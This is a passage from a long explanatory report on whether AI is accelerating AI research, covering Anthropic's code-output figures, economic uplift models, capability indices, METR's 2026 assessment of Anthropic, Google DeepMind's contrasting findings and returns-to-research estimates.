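This share is a poor guide to how much AI raises productivity, because it leaves out the time a person may still spend deciding what to build, explaining it to the model and checking the result. The amount of code per engineer is somewhat more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

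Anthropic says that the eightfold growth "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company also reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion saved changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. This weakens the evidence further, because it shows that code is growing quickly far outside AI research, as it would if AI were simply a good programming tool.

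Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent that long on them, so they were probably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison between models and people is useful, but the 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and real training code is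 presumably much less wasteful already. The test also comes with a goal and a way to measure success, which researchers usually have to work out for themselves.

To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

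In all of these moments, the human had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the human had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. If humans chose badly in one moment out of ten and well in the rest, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would do better than the human about 24% of the time. Nobody knows the real mix, and a Claude judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Still, the rise from 51% to 64% on the same moments suggests that models' research judgement is improving along with their coding.

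In a further experiment, Anthropic let agents direct themselves for longer. It gave them an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap between weak supervision and ideal training they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

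Anthropic has already run into the bottlenecks expected from such uneven progress. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more project ideas than the company can pursue.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff produce, given that they produce eight times as much code. He defines researcher uplift, *U*, as the factor by which everyone would have to speed up at everything, including meetings and thinking, to match the help they get from AI. His simplest model is one that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

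research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI does not help at all with the other work. If code grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, then

*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer when he asked around, and he is quite unsure about it. A lower *β* would reduce the uplift, to 2 at *β* = 1/3 and about 1.7 at *β* = 1/4.

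Cobb–Douglas also fixes how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa therefore tried a more general model with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without the other. When *σ* is high, they are more like butter and margarine. If AI makes coding *g* times faster per hour, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, then

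*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ* − 1)) and *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

The table uses *β* = 0.5 throughout. The middle three columns start from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. The last column starts instead from an eightfold rise in coding output per hour.

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding, if code output rose 8× | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, if code output rose 8× | Uplift, if coding became 8× faster per hour |
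| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | impossible | – | – | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 | 5.7 |

If we know only how much faster coding has become, the estimated overall speed-up depends heavily on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. At *σ* = 0, the model reduces to the simple bottleneck formula, in which making half the work eight times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. At *σ* = 3, the same coding speed gives 5.7.

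The amount of code is more informative because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code were of little use without other work, they would quickly write what they needed and move on. Code output could then rise eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free almost all the time they used to spend on it. If code could easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough. The uplift is between about 2.6 and 3.1 in either case. This range is narrow partly by luck, because the ease of replacing other work with code (*σ*) has almost no effect on the uplift when the increase in code output (*M*) is near *e*², or 7.4.

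Kwa also uses the table to rule out low values of *σ*. He thinks it's reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI makes their coding less than 23 times faster, so *σ* should be at least 0.5.

These estimates treat every line of code as equally valuable, which is doubtful. AI may help more with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, than with code on which a large experiment depends. Kwa tried a version in which the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes code 27-fold, it speeds up high-stakes code threefold. The estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

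AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI as without it (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code and, in Kwa's version with two kinds of code, an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, code per person there was 2.5 times its old level. It then more than tripled within two quarters, although the newer models don't seem much wordier.

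A harder objection is that some of the extra code is barely worth having. Kwa has seen plenty of such code at METR, including a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. His model assumes that people write such things only when it is the best use of their time, but they may also do it for fun or because the company notices how much code they produce. A sceptic can therefore reverse his argument and say that if code and other work are poor substitutes, eight times as much code is a sign that people are writing too much of it.

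Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift for an individual researcher plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one number. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code output has grown only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions whom the eightfold figure describes, since it averages over everyone who contributed code during the past year, and some of them may work on products rather than research.

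Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2×, with a central estimate of about 2.5×. Some of his assumptions lower his estimate, especially the assumption that AI is useless for everything except code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his basic estimate would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×. His calculation makes an uplift near 1× hard to defend, but Rush's corrections, which are not extreme, are enough to bring the estimate below 2×. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how its researchers spend their time and how much of their new code anyone uses.

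### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

Even a correct figure for productivity uplift would not show how much faster AI improves, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic reported the 4× poll in April 2026 in the technical document for Mythos Preview, and estimated there that doubling overall progress "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which suggests an uplift of around 40×.

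Ryan Greenblatt disagrees strongly in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thinks that doubling the pace would take an uplift of only about 5×. In his rough model, the pace of AI research is proportional to

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If researchers become four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress then becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to double, researchers would have to become about 5.3 times as fast. Kwa's lower figure of 3.5 is the speedup needed to double the pace of research alone.

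Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent for researchers and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to several of the disputed uplift figures.

| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55× | Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 2.5× | Kwa's central estimate | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
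| 4× | Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| 12× | Anthropic's October 2026 polls | 1.7× | 2.9× | 4.1× |
| 40× | Anthropic's apparent requirement for doubling | 2.3× | 5.4× | 9.2× |

For a 40× uplift to only double the pace, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, a little below the lowest value Greenblatt considers. His formula may not hold for changes that large, and he trusts it only up to about 30×. But he also mentions a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 8×, far below 40×. Taken literally, the October polls fit his central exponent badly, because a true uplift of 12× would nearly triple the pace, while METR estimated that it had roughly doubled.

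Part of the disagreement may be about what the poll measured. "Four times as productive" can mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. Greenblatt's formula requires a third quantity, which Kwa also uses. It is how much faster everyone would have to work at every task to do equally well without AI. A company gains less from having four times as many people than from having people who work four times as fast, because large teams are hard to coordinate. It may gain even less if AI makes people four times as fast only at last week's tasks, many of which they took on because AI made them easy.

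Anthropic later explained that its March poll had asked about output on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, which removes some of the ambiguity. It added that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than 4×. Greenblatt suspects that the poll mostly captured a general impression. If so, Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double when people's answers reached 40, which would make its claim much less surprising but also much less useful.

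Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave an uplift of 1.55×, which implies that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this fits the speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Greenblatt thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the uplift closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

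Good evidence of a true 4× uplift would move Greenblatt's median estimate for AI that can fully automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. To measure uplift, Redwood Research proposes surveying employees who understand exactly which kind of uplift they are estimating, even if they are not a representative sample, and having an outside party run the survey in the same way at every AI company. Greenblatt expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if uplift proved much lower than they think.

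## The pace of model improvement inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An AI company can measure how fast its models improve instead of estimating how much each researcher gains from AI. If AI is speeding up its own development, models should improve more in a year than they used to. To compare gains across years, researchers combine many benchmarks into a single scale, called a capability index, because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark.

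### How a capability index works

The usual method comes from the statistics of exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes it for an index built from several mathematics tests. Each model has an ability, *θ*. Each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*))).

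A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers the question correctly half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the recorded results. Two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

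The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

To look for acceleration, analysts plot the best score so far against time, choose a date at which the trend may have changed, and fit a line to each side of it:

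acceleration = (points per year after the break) / (points per year before the break).

This ratio makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, though the Celsius scale does. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150. If the second ten-point gain was twice as large an improvement as the first, the pace of progress doubled even though the index rose steadily.

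Lewis is right that this makes the size of any acceleration doubtful. The objection is weaker when only some companies' lines bend. If the scale were distorted around 147 points, for example, every company's line should bend at that score, whatever the date.

### One model and two break dates

Estimates of acceleration can depend heavily on the break date. In spring 2026, Anthropic calculated in the technical document for Mythos Preview that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 if the break came at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and by a factor of 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

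Nearly all of the difference comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic later calculated that its earlier models had gained about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. The model appeared about two months after Opus 4.6. Gaining an extra 5.8 points in that time is a rate of about 35 a year, which added to 13.6 gives 3.6 times the old pace. If the same extra points accumulated over the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, they amount to about 15 a year, and the pace is only 2.1 times the old one. Anthropic's exact figures differ from these because it fitted lines through several models, but the gap between its figures also arises because the same jump produces a steeper trend when the period after the break is shorter.

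Opus 4.7, the next release, came out later in April and scored only about one point above the old line. It didn't change Anthropic's calculation, which uses only models that set a new record, but its score suggests that something particular to Mythos Preview caused much of the jump. Anthropic looked into the cause and credited "specific human research advances made without meaningful assistance from the models then available", in a passage that Hacker News user andsoitis reposted.

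### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI used a program to search for the date when the pace of improvement changed, which reduces the temptation to pick a convenient one. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The program tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two joined lines for each, and kept the date whose lines had the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

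Even this result is imprecise. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 resamples of the data. The 90% interval for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalises extra complexity.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for older models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost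 as well, so it isn't clear from the data whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually.

Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and AI companies have not concentrated on this kind of work. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

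The 2024 acceleration is a useful control case because AI can hardly have caused much of it. METR found that AI was still slowing experienced programmers down in early 2025, and the acceleration is consistent with the arrival of a new training method. A company's models can therefore improve almost twice as fast while people do nearly all the research.

This limits what we can conclude from another such bend. Epoch AI's data cover four years and contain one near-doubling, which suggests, very roughly, a 25% chance in a given year that the pace will nearly double for ordinary reasons. Even if the fast forecast made a doubling certain, seeing one would give a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.25, or 4, in its favor. A probability based on one event is unreliable, but the calculation shows why the cause of a bend matters more than its size.

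### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff used Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the cause. METR published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR more than any AI company had given outside evaluators before. According to the description of METR's access that thezvi quotes, it included:

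- benchmark scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in each stage of training
- training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- surveys of staff by team, and about 15 interviews

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and did some of the analysis themselves, so METR's conclusions were independent, but its data depended partly on Anthropic.

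METR found that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. In the technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, the figure was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

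Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, attributes the estimate to "most" of the staff on the project and mentions continuing disagreement among them. They had initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute.

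The line could also have become steeper because Anthropic's training compute started growing faster. Steady growth in compute is already part of the older, slower trend. METR had the company's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its conclusion doesn't cover the compute researchers need for experiments, which has a weight of 0.45 in Greenblatt's model of research.

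METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this share applies to the extra speed, AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and Anthropic would have sped up about 1.2 times without it. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of just under 4× is enough to raise the overall pace 1.72 times. That uplift is well above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5× and far below the 12× from the October staff polls.

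The evidence METR could publish for the 80% figure is mostly circumstantial. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, can't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work. One said that people can find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which work.

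None of this evidence is convincing by itself. METR says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the trend line bends, which weakens the evidence from timing. The interviews have the same problem as the staff surveys, but they help show how AI contributes. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. Rodriguez reports Anthropic figures showing that Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

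METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that could stop the acceleration within 12 months. It saw no evidence of a serious limit in any of them, but it is not confident in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it got more information. The slow forecast depends on bottlenecks, so this is probably METR's most important finding, though also one of its least certain.

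### What the redactions removed

In exchange for access, METR allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from its report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions freely and to disclose which ones relied on evidence missing from the report.

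The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Public scores give outsiders some idea of the 1.9× slope, so they can debate it, but they have no way to check the 80% or the finding on bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Full publication might not have settled the argument, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

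Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

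Both reasons are plausible, but stronger evidence that AI speeds up research is also more useful to competitors, so companies have more reason to hide it.

### A check against public scores

Rodriguez describes a different reading of the slope from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, which usually brings a one-off jump. Treating that jump separately leaves a line only about 1.4 times as steep as before. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully answer this, because a company can concentrate its compute in one big run without acquiring compute any faster. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the slope was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave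 a result of about 2.

Another objection is that Anthropic may just have been catching up with its competitors. The scores that Epoch AI collected up to September 1, 2026, allow a rough check. The table divides the gain in score between two models by the time between their releases, which is cruder than fitting a line.

| Company | From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
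| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 20.4 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

On these figures, Anthropic's pace of improvement increased by a factor of about 1.7, even with its unreleased models left out. But the best score of any company rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. Anthropic's best model was about five points below that trend in September 2025 and level with it by June 2026, so more than a third of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained in between came from catching up. A distorted scale is also unlikely to explain the speedup, because other companies had passed through the same range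 of scores at a steady rate.

Catching up can't explain the score of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. It scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, about six points above the old trend line. When Epoch AI extended its trend in September, the 90% range for a new record-setting model in early November reached almost exactly 174, so a score that high had about one chance in twenty if the trend hadn't changed. This is some evidence that the trend has changed, but it is again one model, and Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in.

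METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI may matter more than METR thought, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated how much more models can do in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that had been open for decades.

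The report changed minds, which early indicators seldom do. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3× in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who checked the result against public data, had expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration at two years of progress in one year. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Such a threshold addresses a gap that METR (2026) found in Anthropic's February risk report, which did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

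In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's claim was literally true, but a reader was unlikely to guess from it that the figure was within 2% of the threshold.

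No one can measure acceleration that precisely. A result of 1.97, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is consistent with a true value above or below 2. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought after reading its assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up.

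The episode shows that before a company ties a safety measure to an acceleration figure, it has to choose an index and a comparison period and decide whether unreleased models count. Otherwise it can choose among results such as 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 after the fact.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

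Public scores are consistent with this finding. In the table above, Google's progress slows after November 2025, though partly because most of its 2026 releases up to August were smaller Flash models.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a quite different view a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration.

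The two statements from Google DeepMind can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without help, and AI may have helped just enough to keep it steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the rate of progress stayed the same. The interview came after several new Gemini 4 models, so the situation may have changed since October. Frequent releases are poor evidence of that, however, because a company that ships four small improvements instead of one large one has not made more progress. Epoch AI checks whether this effect distorts its own results.

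Google DeepMind's finding is also compatible with METR's. The simplest explanation is that the companies differ. Anthropic may have come to rely on AI agents earlier or for more of its research, or it may have started further behind. The measurements differ as well, because each company's index uses its own set of benchmarks and METR's slope depends on models finished as late as October. Finally, "no significant speed-up" leaves room for a small one, since an acceleration of 1.3×, which METR considers possible for Anthropic too, is easy to miss in an index with only a few models a year.

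AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic reports a much steeper line, so the two findings do not support the idea that heavy use of AI for coding is enough to double the pace. If the fast forecast is right, Google DeepMind's line should steepen within a year or so as its models take on more of the research. If it stays straight while Google uses AI as heavily as Anthropic does, something particular to Anthropic would better explain the difference. Anthropic used an outside evaluator when it examined itself and Google DeepMind did not, so an assessment like METR's at Google would help a great deal.

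### Time horizons and the shortage of hard tasks

METR's time horizon has an advantage over an index because it is measured in human working time, which has meaning outside the test. METR gives a model many tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

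On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

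These results are consistent with rapid progress on well-specified work, but they are weak evidence about its cause. According to Epoch AI, time horizons had already begun growing about 40% faster in October 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The results also measure what the models can do, not how much people, compute and AI each contributed to producing them.

Measuring the time horizon of a strong model is difficult because the test needs some tasks that the model fails. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours when *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cited it, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show at what task length its success rate would fall to half. The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every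 3.6 months. That range is far too wide for one model's result to show whether the pace has changed.

METR can add longer tasks, and has since done so, but they quickly become expensive because someone has to do each one by hand to establish how long it takes. At the $150 an hour METR paid developers in its first trial, one attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $4,000. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the equivalent task in late 2027 would take a person about seven working weeks and cost $40,000. METR would need many such tasks, preferably with several people attempting each.

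Lee points out that long tasks are also harder to keep self-contained, since real projects depend on other people and their goals change along the way. Few seven-week tasks have an answer a computer can check. For the others, METR would have to pay experts to judge the results, and the experts might disagree about which ones were good.

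## Algorithmic efficiency, returns to research and counts of discoveries

If METR is right that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to, mainly because of AI, the pace could still keep rising, stay at twice the old level or fall back. Which happens depends on how quickly research gets harder as people and AI use up the easy improvements, and today's pace is weak evidence about that.

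### The growth equation for research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, then

improvement in *A* per year = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. When *β* is positive, growth slows as *A* rises unless research effort, *R*, rises too.

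The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, or how many doublings of performance follow from each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, past data are enough to estimate it:

returns to research = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of effort).

Even a large speed-up can fade under this equation. Suppose a company's research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so its returns are 1, and *λ* is also 1. AI then suddenly doubles the amount of research the company gets done, but never gets any better at research after that. Efficiency immediately grows twice as fast as before. After six months it is growing 1.4 times as fast as before the boost, and after a year only 1.2 times. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, with efficiency at twice what it would have been without the boost. In the first few months, an outsider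 could easily mistake this for the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

The result is different if AI does all the research and gets better at it as efficiency rises. In the table, the number of chips is fixed, research speed rises in proportion to performance, and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year.

| Returns to research | Performance gain per doubling of effort | Months for the first four doublings of effort | Performance after four doublings |
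| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4× | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 256× |
| 1 | 2× | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4× |

With returns of 2, the first doubling of effort makes the AI four times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the faster AI finishes it in half the time. With returns of 0.5, the AI becomes only 1.4 times as fast while the work still doubles, so progress slows.

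Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that full automation would speed up progress at first whatever the returns to research, because an AI company would have far more researchers than it has now. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the returns. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, faster than the number of human researchers grows, and concludes that returns are probably above 1. But companies also bought much more compute for experiments over the same period. If compute counts as research effort, effort grew faster and returns are lower.

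### Compute needed for a fixed score

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute it took to reach the same score at different dates. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) calculated that reaching the same score in image recognition took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. This method works only for tasks that older systems could already do. An old algorithm might need an enormous amount of compute to match a new capability, or might be unable to match it at all, so the measure leaves out some of the most important advances.

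Estimates for language models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at about threefold a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. If research effort triples every year, that interval alone allows returns to research from 0.5 to 1.5.

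Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole of model development, 3.5-fold a year from a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and others and tenfold from a 2026 article by Ho. They use the threefold figure themselves. They also take staff and experimental compute to be growing about threefold a year, which gives returns of 1. Their full condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

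(returns to research) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from efficiency) > 1.

The last term is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. With returns of 1, each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5 to research effort, which gives their threshold of about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of efficiency growth.

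| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Returns to research | Required research gain per index point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, so the condition holds only in the last row. This is weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The 9% rests on Anthropic's disputed staff poll, and research effort may be growing much faster than threefold now that AI does some of the work, which would lower the returns. The threshold also ranges from 7% to 42%, depending on which published estimate is used. Companies could narrow this range by disclosing how much compute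 they have used to train their models since 2024, because outsiders' estimates for those years are poor.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

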